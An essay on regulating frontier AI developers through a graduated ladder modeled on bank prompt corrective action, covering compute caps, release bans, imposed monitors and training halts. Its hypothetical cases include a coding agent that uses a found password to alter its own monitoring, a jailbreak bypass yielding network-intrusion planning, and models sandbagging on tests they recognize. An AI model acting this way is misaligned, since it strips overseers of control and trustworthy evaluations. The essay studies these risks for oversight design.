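# Restrictions for Each Step of a Graduated Intervention Ladder for AI Developers

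## How bank regulators tighten restrictions in steps, and a matching ladder for AI developers

An intervention ladder is a set of restrictions that a regulator imposes on a firm in steps, each more severe than the last, as the firm's condition worsens. Each step, with its restrictions, is called a rung. The best-known American example is prompt corrective action, which applies to banks. Congress enacted it in 1991, after a decade in which supervisors had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open while their losses grew. A bank that runs short of capital first faces limits on its growth, then may lose its managers, and finally is taken over by the government.

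Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, pose a similar timing problem. A regulator who waits for proof of serious harm will often act too late, and one who can only shut the company down will be slow to do so. Banking is a good place to start because its statutes and regulations define the steps numerically, and regulators use them.

### Five categories of capital

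Suppose a bank holds $100 million in loans and securities and owes $95 million to depositors and other creditors. The remaining $5 million is its capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. Once the capital is gone, further losses fall largely on the Deposit Insurance Fund, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses to repay insured depositors. The purpose of prompt corrective action, under title 12, section 1831o of the U.S. Code, is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund."

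Regulators measure capital with four main ratios. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' equity) by average total assets. The other three divide different measures of capital by risk-weighted assets, a sum that leaves out Treasury bonds and counts ordinary business loans in full. The first uses only common equity. The second uses tier 1 capital, which adds some kinds of preferred stock. The third uses total capital, which adds weaker protection against losses, such as long-term debt that ranks behind other creditors. The thresholds below come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, the online text of the rule for national banks as of July 2026. The Federal Reserve's parallel rule, also in eCFR, has the same thresholds for the top category.

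| Category | Total ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Common equity ratio | Leverage ratio | Main restrictions that begin here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividend or management fee that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | No brokered deposits (money that middlemen place) without a waiver |
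| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% | Limit on asset growth; approval for acquisitions, branches and new lines of business |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% | At least one measure from a statutory menu, including changes of directors and officers; limits on executive pay |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | tangible equity at 2% of total assets or less | Receiver or conservator within 90 days, or a documented alternative |

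A bank must meet every ratio to stay in either of the top two categories. Suppose the bank with $5 million of capital, all of it common equity, has $60 million of risk-weighted assets. Its leverage ratio is 5 percent and each of its other ratios is about 8.3 percent. It meets every requirement for the top category except the 10 percent total ratio, so it is only adequately capitalized. If it then writes off a $1 million loan, its total ratio falls to about 6.8 percent and it becomes undercapitalized, even though its leverage ratio is still just above the 4 percent minimum.

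A bank under an order to hold a specific level of capital cannot count as well capitalized, whatever its ratios, and the largest banks face an additional leverage test. Small banks can opt for a single, higher leverage ratio in place of the other measures. Regulators cut that ratio from 9 to 8 percent, effective July 1, 2026, and extended the time a bank may stay in the scheme after it stops qualifying from two quarters to four, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies finalize changes to community bank leverage ratio* (2026). The American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal, had urged both changes, so the industry can lobby to change thresholds even when they are numerical.

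### What each category brings

An undercapitalized bank may not increase its average total assets from one quarter to the next unless the regulator has accepted its plan for restoring capital, the growth fits that plan, and its ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough to make it adequately capitalized in a reasonable time. To make an acquisition, open a branch or enter a new line of business, the bank needs either an accepted plan and a finding that the step would further it, or the approval of the FDIC's board.

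At the significantly undercapitalized level, the regulator must take at least one action from a list in the U.S. Code. It can order the bank to sell shares, to shrink, or to alter, reduce or end any activity the regulator considers excessively risky. It can cap the interest the bank pays on deposits and restrict its dealings with affiliates. It can also order a new board election and require the bank to dismiss directors or senior officers and hire qualified replacements whom the regulator approves. The regulator can require the dismissal only of people who had held office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalized, which spares managers who joined recently to repair the damage.

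Congress limited the regulator's choice from the menu by creating a presumption in favor of three items: new capital or a merger, tighter rules on affiliates, and the cap on deposit rates. The regulator must take these unless it determines that they would not serve the statute's purpose. It may also use the menu one category earlier, against a merely undercapitalized bank, if it finds that necessary. A bank that fails to produce an acceptable restoration plan, or to carry it out, is subject to the menu as well.

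A critically undercapitalized bank needs the FDIC's written approval for any material transaction outside its usual business and for changes to its charter or accounting methods. After 60 days, it must normally stop payments on its subordinated debt. Within 90 days, the regulator must appoint a receiver or conservator, or document why another action would better serve the law's purpose. That alternative lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for a bank that officials certify as viable.

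Under the procedures for national banks in eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action*, some requirements apply automatically once a bank has notice of its category. These are limits on payouts, growth, expansion and executive pay, the duty to file a plan and, in the lowest category, curbs on activities and debt payments. The regulator chooses among the other measures, such as orders to raise capital, stop an activity, or replace directors and officers.

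For the automatic restrictions, the due date of the bank's quarterly financial report can serve as notice. Measures the regulator chooses normally take longer, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, must first announce its intention and usually give the bank at least 14 days to respond. If the agency decides it must act quickly, it can skip these steps and issue a directive that takes effect immediately. The bank may appeal, but the directive stays in force during the appeal unless the agency suspends it.

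Regulators can also move a bank down for reasons other than its capital ratios. If, after notice and a chance for a hearing, the regulator finds that a bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition or has not corrected a poor examination rating, it may treat the bank as if it were one category lower. It cannot move a bank into the critical category this way. This power may soon narrow. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) describes a rule, effective November 2, 2026, under which a practice counts as unsafe or unsound only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. AI developers have no capital ratio, so a regulator moving one up or down a ladder would be relying on similar judgments about its condition and practices, which firms can contest and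 agencies can redefine.

Formal directives under the statute are also fairly rare. In *Preparing Banks for the Next Round of Challenges*, an advisory from a law firm that works for banks, Kaplan and Shafer (2025) point out that regulators far more often use their ordinary enforcement powers, such as cease-and-desist orders, and that nearly all of those cases end by consent. A bank that has become undercapitalized has probably been under such an order for some time. If negotiations with regulators fail, the bank faces the ladder's restrictions.

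### Conservatorship, receivership and early seizure

A conservator takes over a failing institution to keep it running and preserve its value so that it can return to private control, while a receiver sells the institution or its parts, settles creditors' claims and winds up the old company. The FDIC can fill either role for an insured bank. Kaplan and Shafer write that when a bank is seized, the shareholders usually lose everything, new people typically replace the board and management, and a buyer takes over all or part of the bank. Outright liquidation is uncommon.

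Regulators seize a failing bank while it still has some capital on its books. Congress required them to set the critical level between tangible equity of 2 percent of assets and 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio (2.6 percent, given today's 4 percent minimum), and they chose 2 percent. The margin exists because a failing bank's books tend to overstate its capital. Loans that look sound on paper sell for less, and losses continue while officials prepare the takeover. Owners also have more reason to gamble as their stake approaches zero, because a successful bet would save them and the insurance fund would cover the losses from a failed one.

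A small bank's failure in 2026 shows how quickly a bank can drop from one step to the next. The Federal Reserve's *Prompt Corrective Action Directive Issued Upon Consent* (2026) classified Small Business Bank, of Lenexa, Kansas, as significantly undercapitalized as of June 18. Banking Dive reported that the bank had 30 days to sell shares, find a buyer or take other necessary measures. It also reported that the bank had been in trouble with its supervisors twice since 2023, first over many problems, including staffing, internal controls and capital, and then over its defenses against money laundering. On July 17 the state regulator closed the bank as critically undercapitalized and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner (2026) told customers that the bank's one office would reopen the following Monday as a branch of another Kansas bank and that their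 deposits would move automatically.

The seizure came 29 days after the date of the Federal Reserve's finding, and the fund still lost money. As of March 31, the bank had reported total assets of $73 million and deposits of about $69 million, according to the FDIC (2026). American Banker's *Kansas bank becomes second in a week to fail, fourth this year* (2026) estimates that the failure will cost the fund roughly $5.7 million, about 8 percent of the bank's assets. The swing from a surplus of assets over deposits to a loss must partly reflect the bank's continuing operating losses and, presumably, the gap between book values and what a buyer would pay. One tiny bank is weak evidence about the average cost of failures, but this case does show that a trigger set above zero can still be too low to prevent a loss.

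### The AI terms

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person or a program) scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this phase to turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions, writes working software or carries out long tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point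 operations (FLOP). Inference is running a finished model to get answers. It doesn't change the weights, but it also uses a great deal of hardware, often the same hardware that could train the next model.

Release means making a model available to people outside the company. The developer can sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers, and can later cut that access off. It can also publish the weights, after which no order to the developer will bring them back. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes internal deployment as a laboratory's use of a model in its own research, testing and production work. The paper argues that internal deployment deserves attention first because it often comes before release, involves the most capable versions, and largely escapes rules that apply only when a product reaches the market. A company could obey a complete ban on releasing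 a model and still use that model to design its successor.

### A working ladder of five rungs

With those terms in place, the bank measures have rough counterparts for an AI developer:

| Rung | Bank measure | AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute caps | Limit on asset growth; order to shrink | Limit on how much computing power a developer may use, or on how fast that use may grow |
| 2. Access restrictions | Bar on brokered deposits; order to alter or reduce a risky activity | Limits on who may use a released model, or on what it may do for them |
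| 3. Release bans | Prior approval for new lines of business; order to end a risky activity | Order not to make a new model available, or to withdraw an available one |
| 4. Imposed monitors, staff and managers | Close monitoring; new board election; dismissal of officers; approved hires | Outside monitor with access to the company; required safety staff; replacement of executives |
| 5. Training halt and custody of weights | Conservatorship or receivership | Order to stop some or all training; government possession or control of the weights |
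| Beside every rung | Capital restoration plan | Remediation plan, a set of repairs whose completion is the condition for lifting restrictions |

This ladder adapts the bank rules for analysis and is not a law in force. It separates some measures that the bank rules group together. Undercapitalized banks face both a growth limit and an approval requirement for new business. In the next category down, regulators choose from a list that includes orders to stop an activity and orders to replace managers. The ladder puts these four measures on separate rungs because, for an AI developer, they differ considerably in how burdensome they are and what they prevent. Whether each measure is on the right rung needs to be tested separately.

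Monitoring moves furthest between the bank ladder and the AI ladder. Close monitoring is among the first things an undercapitalized bank faces, and it adds little because examiners inspect healthy banks too. American AI developers have no equivalent routine inspections. Mehta notes that two federal offices might take in reports on AI incidents, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the government's AI testing center, but neither has a mandate to require such reports. Giving an outsider free access to the laboratory is therefore a much bigger step for an AI company than for a bank, which is the argument for placing monitoring on the fourth rung. A fair objection is that a regulator should start with monitoring, because it needs to see inside the company to judge whether any other rung is justified.

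Mehta's paper adapts six mechanisms for AI from Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They include capital buffers, stricter treatment of the largest institutions and "living wills" (plans that a bank writes in advance for its own failure), but not prompt corrective action. Controls in Mehta's scheme tighten with a model's risk, through measures such as network isolation, restrictions on the tools a model can use, caps on the speed of deployment and compulsory audits. Unlike this ladder, the scheme has no fixed sequence of rungs that ends in new management or custody of weights, and Mehta proposes to begin with a voluntary pilot.

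The scheme does offer a candidate for the missing ratio. One of its three metrics, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1: its autonomy relative to the most independent system in the sector, and its reach relative to the most widely deployed one. A model with half the autonomy and a fifth of the reach of those leaders scores a tenth of its effective training compute. A powerful model that the developer keeps sealed off would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for reach above a certain capability. Of the other two metrics, one counts hours of adversarial testing, with more weight for independent testers who have deeper access, and the other measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta says the access weights are placeholders, and nobody has yet calibrated the metrics against real cases.

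Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banking. Auditors can check whether a bank's balance sheet adds up, but they have no comparable check on claims about what a model can do. Markets do not constantly reprice an AI laboratory's risk as they do a bank's. AI has no central bank to limit the damage once safeguards have failed. AI capabilities also change over weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years. The bank timetable allows 45 days to file a plan, 60 more for the regulator to review it, and 90 days between critical undercapitalization and seizure. A developer under restriction could train and begin using a new model within any of those periods. If an AI ladder copied the bank deadlines as well as the steps, regulators would often be acting on a model that the company had already replaced.

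## What makes a restriction fit a rung

Copying the order of the bank measures could go as wrong as copying their deadlines. A weakening bank meets limits on its growth early and loses its managers late, and the five-rung ladder puts compute caps and imposed managers in the same positions. Whether those positions suit an AI developer depends on what each measure does about the danger and what it costs. Six tests cover this:

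- Whether the measure reduces the hazard at issue. Cutting off customers does nothing about a thief who copies the weights from the developer's own servers.
- How fast it acts. A company can revoke a password in minutes, but it needs months to hire a safety team.
- Whether the regulator can undo it. A postponed release can go ahead later, while customers who have moved to a rival may never return.
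- What it costs outsiders. If a hospital has built its record-keeping on a model, withdrawing the model disrupts the hospital too.
- Whether anyone can check compliance. Outsiders can see that a model is off the market, but not whether staff still use it.
- Whether it gives the developer a reason to repair. A ban that ends when the company passes specified tests does so much better than a ban with no stated end.

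A measure that doesn't pass the hazard test for a particular failure doesn't belong on any rung for that failure, however mild the measure is. The other tests help a regulator choose among the measures that pass. Those that are quick, easy to undo and place little burden on outsiders can go on the lower rungs, because ordering them by mistake does little damage.

### Sanction, precaution and repair

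A regulator can impose the same measure for three purposes. A sanction penalizes a violation so that the company and its rivals have less reason to repeat it. A precaution reduces a danger while the facts are still uncertain, whether or not anyone is at fault. A repair measure makes the company fix the underlying problem, for example by requiring a plan with deadlines. A release ban could punish a company for hiding test results, protect the public from a model that nobody has tested, or press the company to run the tests.

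A restriction's purpose determines what the regulator has to show and when the restriction should end. A sanction needs proof of a violation and should match the seriousness of that violation. A precaution needs evidence of danger and should end when the danger does, even if the company behaved badly. A repair measure ends when someone has verified the repair. If a regulator confuses these purposes and punishes the company for a flawed model with a 90-day release ban, the model can go on sale on day 91 with the flaw still in it.

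The restrictions on the bank ladder are mostly for precaution and repair. A bank whose borrowers default in a recession faces limits on its growth even if its managers did nothing wrong. The best-known theory of graduated enforcement is instead about how to get companies to obey the law.

### The enforcement pyramid

That theory comes from John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, who developed it with Ian Ayres in a 1992 book. He summarized the argument in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a paper he delivered in 1989. He argues that some companies obey a law only when doing so is profitable. Most obey most of the time because it is the law, and the same executive may reason either way on different occasions. Companies will exploit regulators who only persuade whenever profit is the stronger motive, but regulators who mostly punish lose the goodwill of companies that meant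 to comply.

Punishment also takes a lot of a regulator's resources. In Braithwaite's example, a punitive mining inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines. Punishing an industry also teaches it to resist. Companies hunt for loopholes, officials write narrower rules to close them, and inspectors concentrate on simple, visible violations while deeper problems continue. The last premise is that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion in industries where technology changes faster than the rules.

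Braithwaite concludes that a regulator should start with persuasion, get tough with companies that cheat, and forgive them once they cooperate again. John Scholz had already reached the same strategy by assuming that companies care only about cost. He modeled enforcement as a repeated game in which each side can gain by cheating but both do better if neither does. Braithwaite treats this agreement between opposite accounts of human motives as a reason to trust the strategy.

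The enforcement pyramid arranges a regulator's responses in a series of steps. Most regulatory work happens at the wide base, where officials use persuasion. Above that come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, license suspension and, at the peak, license revocation. A regulator with several steps has more credibility than one with a single drastic power. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the stations know this. An AI regulator whose only power was to stop all training would have the same problem, which is a good argument for middle rungs whatever companies' motives are.

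Braithwaite also suggests that a severe measure at the top makes mild ones at the bottom work better. In a survey of 96 Australian agencies, those with the greatest powers, such as the central bank, which could take over banks, almost never used them. He acknowledges that the survey could not show whether those agencies achieved more.

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, collect the main objections. One is that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the upper levels. They note the reply that trying persuasion first preserves companies' sense of being treated fairly, on which voluntary compliance depends. This reply is persuasive for sanctions but much less so for precautions, because a regulator can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model immediately and hold a hearing about blame later.

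Another objection is that companies often respond more to competitors than to regulators, which seems likely for AI developers racing each other. Braithwaite later accepted that regulators should negotiate with well-meaning companies, deter calculating ones, and revoke the licenses of incompetent or irrational ones. That requires officials to judge a company's character, and a calculating company has an incentive to appear well-meaning.

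Karen Yeung, a legal scholar whom Baldwin and Black cite, objects that the pyramid bases punishment on lack of cooperation instead of harm. A cooperative company that causes widespread damage may be punished lightly, while an uncooperative one is punished heavily for a minor breach. Separating the three purposes answers much of this objection, because precautions can then depend on the size of the danger and sanctions on the company's conduct.

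Baldwin and Black also point out that agencies may not escalate at all, because they lack the tools or fear the political consequences. They add that legislatures sometimes dictate the response, as with prompt corrective action. They treat such mandates as a legal obstacle to flexible enforcement, but mandates also help with the political problem, because a regulator who must act has less to fear from acting.

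The evidence for the pyramid is thinner than its influence suggests. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, observe that researchers have rarely tested the overall theory, although its ideals draw on substantial evidence. Supporters often cite the American official Chester Bowles's rule of thumb that 20 percent of those a rule covers will obey automatically, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the rest will obey if they think the evaders get caught. According to *Building Better Compliance*, this estimate came from his experience and never had systematic research behind it. The *responsive regulation* page on John Braithwaite's website lists later studies that he counts as support for the theory.

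Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, suggests that responsive regulation works better when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and the company plans for the long term. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator would deal with each of them often, but a company trying to beat a rival to the next model may not plan for the long term.

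Braithwaite (2002) warns in *Rewards and Regulation* that rewards partway up a regulatory pyramid create a moral hazard, since companies may misbehave to earn them. Lifting a restriction should therefore return a developer to the ordinary rules without any added reward.

### Where banks and AI developers differ

When a bank stops growing, the deposits that the insurance fund might have to repay largely stop growing too, and ordering the bank to shrink reduces them. A compute cap can slow the next model, but the existing model remains as capable as before, its customers can still use it, and its weights stay on the same servers. A cap that also covered inference would reduce use of that model, but a single harmful answer takes very little computing power.

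Bank capital also has no counterpart in AI development. New capital helps a bank absorb losses whether they come from fraud or bad property loans, but an AI developer cannot make up for poor testing with excellent security. The right restriction therefore depends on the kind of failure and its severity, and a single ordered list cannot show both.

Finally, a bank's losses fall largely on a fund that other banks replenish through their premiums. Regulators can risk moving gradually because money can repair most of the damage if they are too slow. Money cannot recover stolen model weights, and the victims of a cyberattack may have no one to repay them.

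### The closest published translation

Mehta's early warning and response system, from July 2026, goes furthest in adapting bank supervision to AI. It has two layers. In one, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws such as backdoors. A government coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends them to expert groups that have already prepared their responses.

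The other layer sets the buffers, the extra testing, time and auditing that a developer must provide before it can use a model more freely. Mehta illustrates them with Model X, an imaginary research agent that about 400 of a company's researchers use. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. With autonomy at 0.70 and reach at 0.15, its Effective Compute-at-Risk is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier begins. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do with its tools, so autonomy and reach have ranges, and Mehta's rule uses the top of each. Those values, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, raise the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts Model X in the strictest tier.

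Mehta attributes this result to partial disclosure, but full disclosure about the tools alone would not change it. If the company proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, a reach of 0.25 would still give 5.25 × 10²⁵. Proving that reach was exactly 0.15 would change the result, because even an autonomy of 0.85 would then give only about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Model X also falls short on testing. Its testers have spent 1,680 hours attacking it, but only 588 count toward the required 1,000, because Mehta discounts hours by the company's own staff and by outsiders with limited access. Its safety behavior scores 0.62 for consistency, below the minimum of 0.75. The company must therefore restrict the agent's network connections, stop it from writing to the system that feeds code into products, and give it no new users or tools until independent evaluators have tested it.

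The company has a reason to give testers more access. Fully independent testers could make up the shortfall in 412 hours with complete access to the model's internals, but would need 1,030 hours with the limited access that the government testers had in the example. Unlike a bank's growth limit, this one applies to the users and tools of an existing model, so it reduces a present danger, which a cap on training compute cannot do.

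The basic buffer depends on recent measurements, taken over weeks to a few quarters. A faster trigger tightens controls without waiting for those measurements if a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold that regulators set in advance. Requirements for the leading developers also rise when capabilities across the sector improve faster.

The scheme covers models that developers use internally. It does not cover products already on sale or companies that refuse to comply. Mehta expects developers to try to improve their scores without reducing the danger, as banks did with risk-weighted assets, and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits in response.

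### Four failures

Suppose a regulator finds one failure at each of four developers. At the first, hundreds of employees can copy the weights of its best model without a second person's approval. At the second, users have found a way to phrase requests that gets a released model to plan computer network break-ins. At the third, a coding agent has used a password it came across to change its own monitoring settings. The fourth is about to release a model without the required tests for biological risks. The entries below are rough judgments about these hypothetical cases.

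| | Weak security around weights | Bypassed safeguards | Agent outside its authority | Missing evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cut staff access; appoint a security monitor | Switch off the abused function or limit it to vetted users | Suspend the agent and any training that gives it tools | Hold the release until testers finish |
| Reduces the hazard? | Yes, unless a copy is already out | Yes, if the weights are still private | Yes, if staff can find every running copy | For the public; internal use can continue |
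| Speed | Hours for access, weeks for a monitor | Hours to days | Minutes, if staff can act without approval | Immediate |
| Can be undone? | Easily | Easily | Yes, with some lost work | Yes, with some lost sales |
| Cost to outsiders | Almost none | Legitimate users lose the function | Small, unless customers rely on the agent | Small, since nobody depends on the model yet |
| Checking | Needs someone inside | Anyone with an account can retry the bypass | Needs internal logs | Easy to see that tests happened, hard to judge them |
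| Reason to repair | Staff regain access when controls pass a test | Sales resume | Research resumes | The launch can go ahead |
| Rung | 4 | 2, then 3 | Brief use of 5, then 4 | 3 |

The bank order is most misleading in the security case. The first three rungs limit computing power, customers and releases, but none of them stops a thief from copying the weights. A regulator who tried them in turn would leave the weights exposed for months, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. An outside monitor burdens the company far more than a compute cap does, but places almost no burden on the public. If the company has nowhere safe to keep a stronger model, it should also wait to train one.

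Starting with a compute cap could slow the repair of the bypassed safeguards, because the company may need that computing power to retrain the model or to run a second model that screens requests. A bank's growth limit, by contrast, doesn't prevent the bank from raising capital. If repeated fixes fail, or the company cannot separate the abused function from the rest of the model, the regulator should move to withdrawal. The same trick may also work on a rival's model, in which case abusers can switch and restricting one developer achieves little. Mehta's coordinator would flag any type of bypass that succeeds at two or more companies within a reporting period.

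For agents, whether a restriction fits depends on how quickly it takes effect. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used methods from aviation and other hazardous industries to analyze coding agents inside a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they identify is that staff order an agent to stop only after it has done the damage, because approval takes too long or the warning arrives late. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing agents' work after a session ends, so a warning can come after the company has adopted the agent's code. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published safety frameworks name someone who may widen a model's use but nobody who may narrow it, though they caution that companies may have unpublished arrangements.

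No regulator can issue an order within minutes, so the company's own staff need authority in advance to stop an agent. The regulator can then keep it stopped until an independent examiner has looked at what happened. The halt has to cover training as well as the company's offices, because models often use tools during reinforcement learning and the agent could otherwise keep acting there. This puts a measure from the top rung first, but a halt, unlike the seizure of a bank, can be mild. Its severity depends on its scope and length, and stopping one training run for two days is milder than dismissing an executive.

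Missing evaluations are the closest parallel to bank regulation, where a bank that fails to produce an acceptable capital plan faces stronger measures. A release ban suits an untested model because the ban ends when testing is complete, but the model also needs limits on internal use, like those on Model X. Completed tests may still mislead, since Mehta cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize.

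If the model had been on sale for a year with no sign of harm, a deadline for the tests and a freeze on new customers would make more sense than withdrawing it, which would hurt its users for an uncertain benefit. If a careful company had done the tests but filed the results late, a warning letter would be enough.

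## Caps on compute and the growth of training

A compute cap limits an AI developer much as a growth limit restricts a weak bank, and the five-rung ladder places it on the lowest rung. A bank regulator has one obvious quantity to limit, total assets, but a developer uses computing power in several ways, and a cap on one use may leave the others free to grow.

### Five things a cap could limit

Suppose a developer has 1 million AI chips. It uses 500,000 to answer customers' requests, 300,000 for its researchers' experiments and 100,000 to train its next flagship model. The remaining 100,000 run AI agents that do automated AI research, writing code and designing experiments for that model.

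| Limit on | What it would restrain | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one training run | Very large single runs | Experiments, series of smaller runs, research agents |
| Total computing power held | All uses together | Chips moved from customers to training |
| Yearly growth of that total | Sudden expansion | Anything the developer can do with its present chips |
| Share spent on capability work | Chips moved from customers to training | Growth of the total; capability work relabeled as safety work |
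| Compute for automated AI research | AI systems speeding up the design of their successors | Research that people lead |

A limit on a single training run would be the easiest for regulators to write, since it is one number of operations. It suits cases where they worry that the next model will be too large a jump. But final runs are a small part of the computing that laboratories do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training of its released models.

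Under a limit on its total number of chips, the developer in the example could move 200,000 chips from serving customers to training and triple the computing power for its next model without buying anything. A growth limit would allow the same shift. It is the closest of the five to the bank rule, and the gentlest, because the developer keeps everything it has. If the limit is a percentage, it also favors the largest developer, since 50 percent growth gives this developer 500,000 more chips and a rival a tenth its size only 50,000.

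A limit on the share of compute used for capability work would stop developers from moving chips from serving customers to training. Training, experiments and research agents already use half of the chips, so a 50 percent limit would prevent that share from growing. Deciding what counts as capability work is difficult. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, and the company will know far more than the regulator about which purpose came first.

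The limit on automated research is the cap aimed most specifically at one danger, that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check the results. It also needs the most careful definition, because an agent that uses only a few chips itself may start experiments that occupy thousands. If only the agents' own chips counted, a few agents could direct most of the company's research even under a very low cap.

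### Why a freeze on hardware is not a freeze on progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, through better training data, model designs and training methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures these gains, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses 5 times as much hardware as a year ago and its methods are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 15 times as large. If its hardware were then frozen, its effective compute would still triple each year at the same rate of efficiency gains.

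| | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, hardware growing 5 times a year | 15 times a year | 30 times a year |
| Effective compute, hardware frozen | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
| Time under a freeze to match one unrestricted year | about 2.5 years | about 1.9 years |
| Yearly hardware cut that would hold effective compute level | two-thirds | five-sixths |

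The third row shows how many years of threefold growth produce a fifteenfold gain (log 15 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5), and how many years of sixfold growth produce a thirtyfold gain (log 30 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.9). The freeze therefore makes progress about 2.5 times slower in the first case and 1.9 times slower in the second. After two years, an unrestricted rival has 25 times as much effective compute as the company, whatever the rate of efficiency gains. Faster efficiency gains therefore make a freeze less protective without reducing the company's disadvantage.

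Estimates of both growth rates are uncertain. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in a study for Epoch AI, found that the training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that of leading language models about fivefold a year more recently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A rate of 3 is near the middle of this range, and a rate of 6 is slightly above it.

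The data behind that estimate end in 2023, before AI agents did much research. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, recently studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. That figure includes the effect of extra hardware, so it doesn't show that efficiency gains have doubled, but it is a reason to take the 6-times column seriously.

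The arithmetic also treats the two factors as independent, but researchers find better methods by running experiments, so a hardware freeze should eventually slow efficiency gains as well. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been able to use more than eight high-end chips. The easiest improvements may have come first, so future ones may need more compute. Still, the result suggests that a cap mild enough for the first rung would do little to slow the search for better methods.

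### The Wells Fargo asset cap

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized, and the bank had charged borrowers for car insurance they didn't need. The Federal Reserve applied the cap to the bank's average assets over two quarters, so briefly exceeding it was not a violation.

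The bank had 60 days to submit plans for a more effective board and better risk management. It also agreed to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. The cap had no end date. To have it lifted, the bank had to get its plans approved, carry them out and pass an outside review. The bank expected to complete the review by September 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 3, 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it. The Fed kept other parts of the order in force.

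Wells Fargo at first expected the order to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, less than 2 percent of its 2017 profit. By August 2020, Bloomberg estimated the lost profit at about $4 billion. At the end of 2024 the bank still had about $1.93 trillion in assets, while JPMorgan Chase had grown from about $2.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion, partly by buying a failed bank in 2023.

Asset growth had not caused the false accounts, and limiting it did not protect customers directly. The cap put pressure on the bank to fix its problems, but it worked slowly. In September 2021, more than three years after the cap began, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank $250 million, partly for failing to carry out another order from 2018. An AI regulator that used a cap to pressure a developer would need another way to contain the danger in the meantime.

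In April 2020 the Federal Reserve adjusted its cap on Wells Fargo without abandoning it. It let the bank exceed the limit with pandemic loans to small businesses, on condition that the bank gave up the benefits from them. An AI regulator could similarly exempt computing power used for safety testing, though loans under a government program are much easier to identify than safety research.

Inflation also makes a fixed dollar cap tighter each year, and consumer prices rose roughly 30 percent while the bank's cap was in force. A fixed cap on operations becomes looser, because each operation accomplishes more as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, a run at a cap of 10²⁶ operations would after two years accomplish as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations did when the regulator set the cap. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to keep it equally strict, and defend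 each reduction against the company's objections.

### The limit on Boeing 737 MAX production

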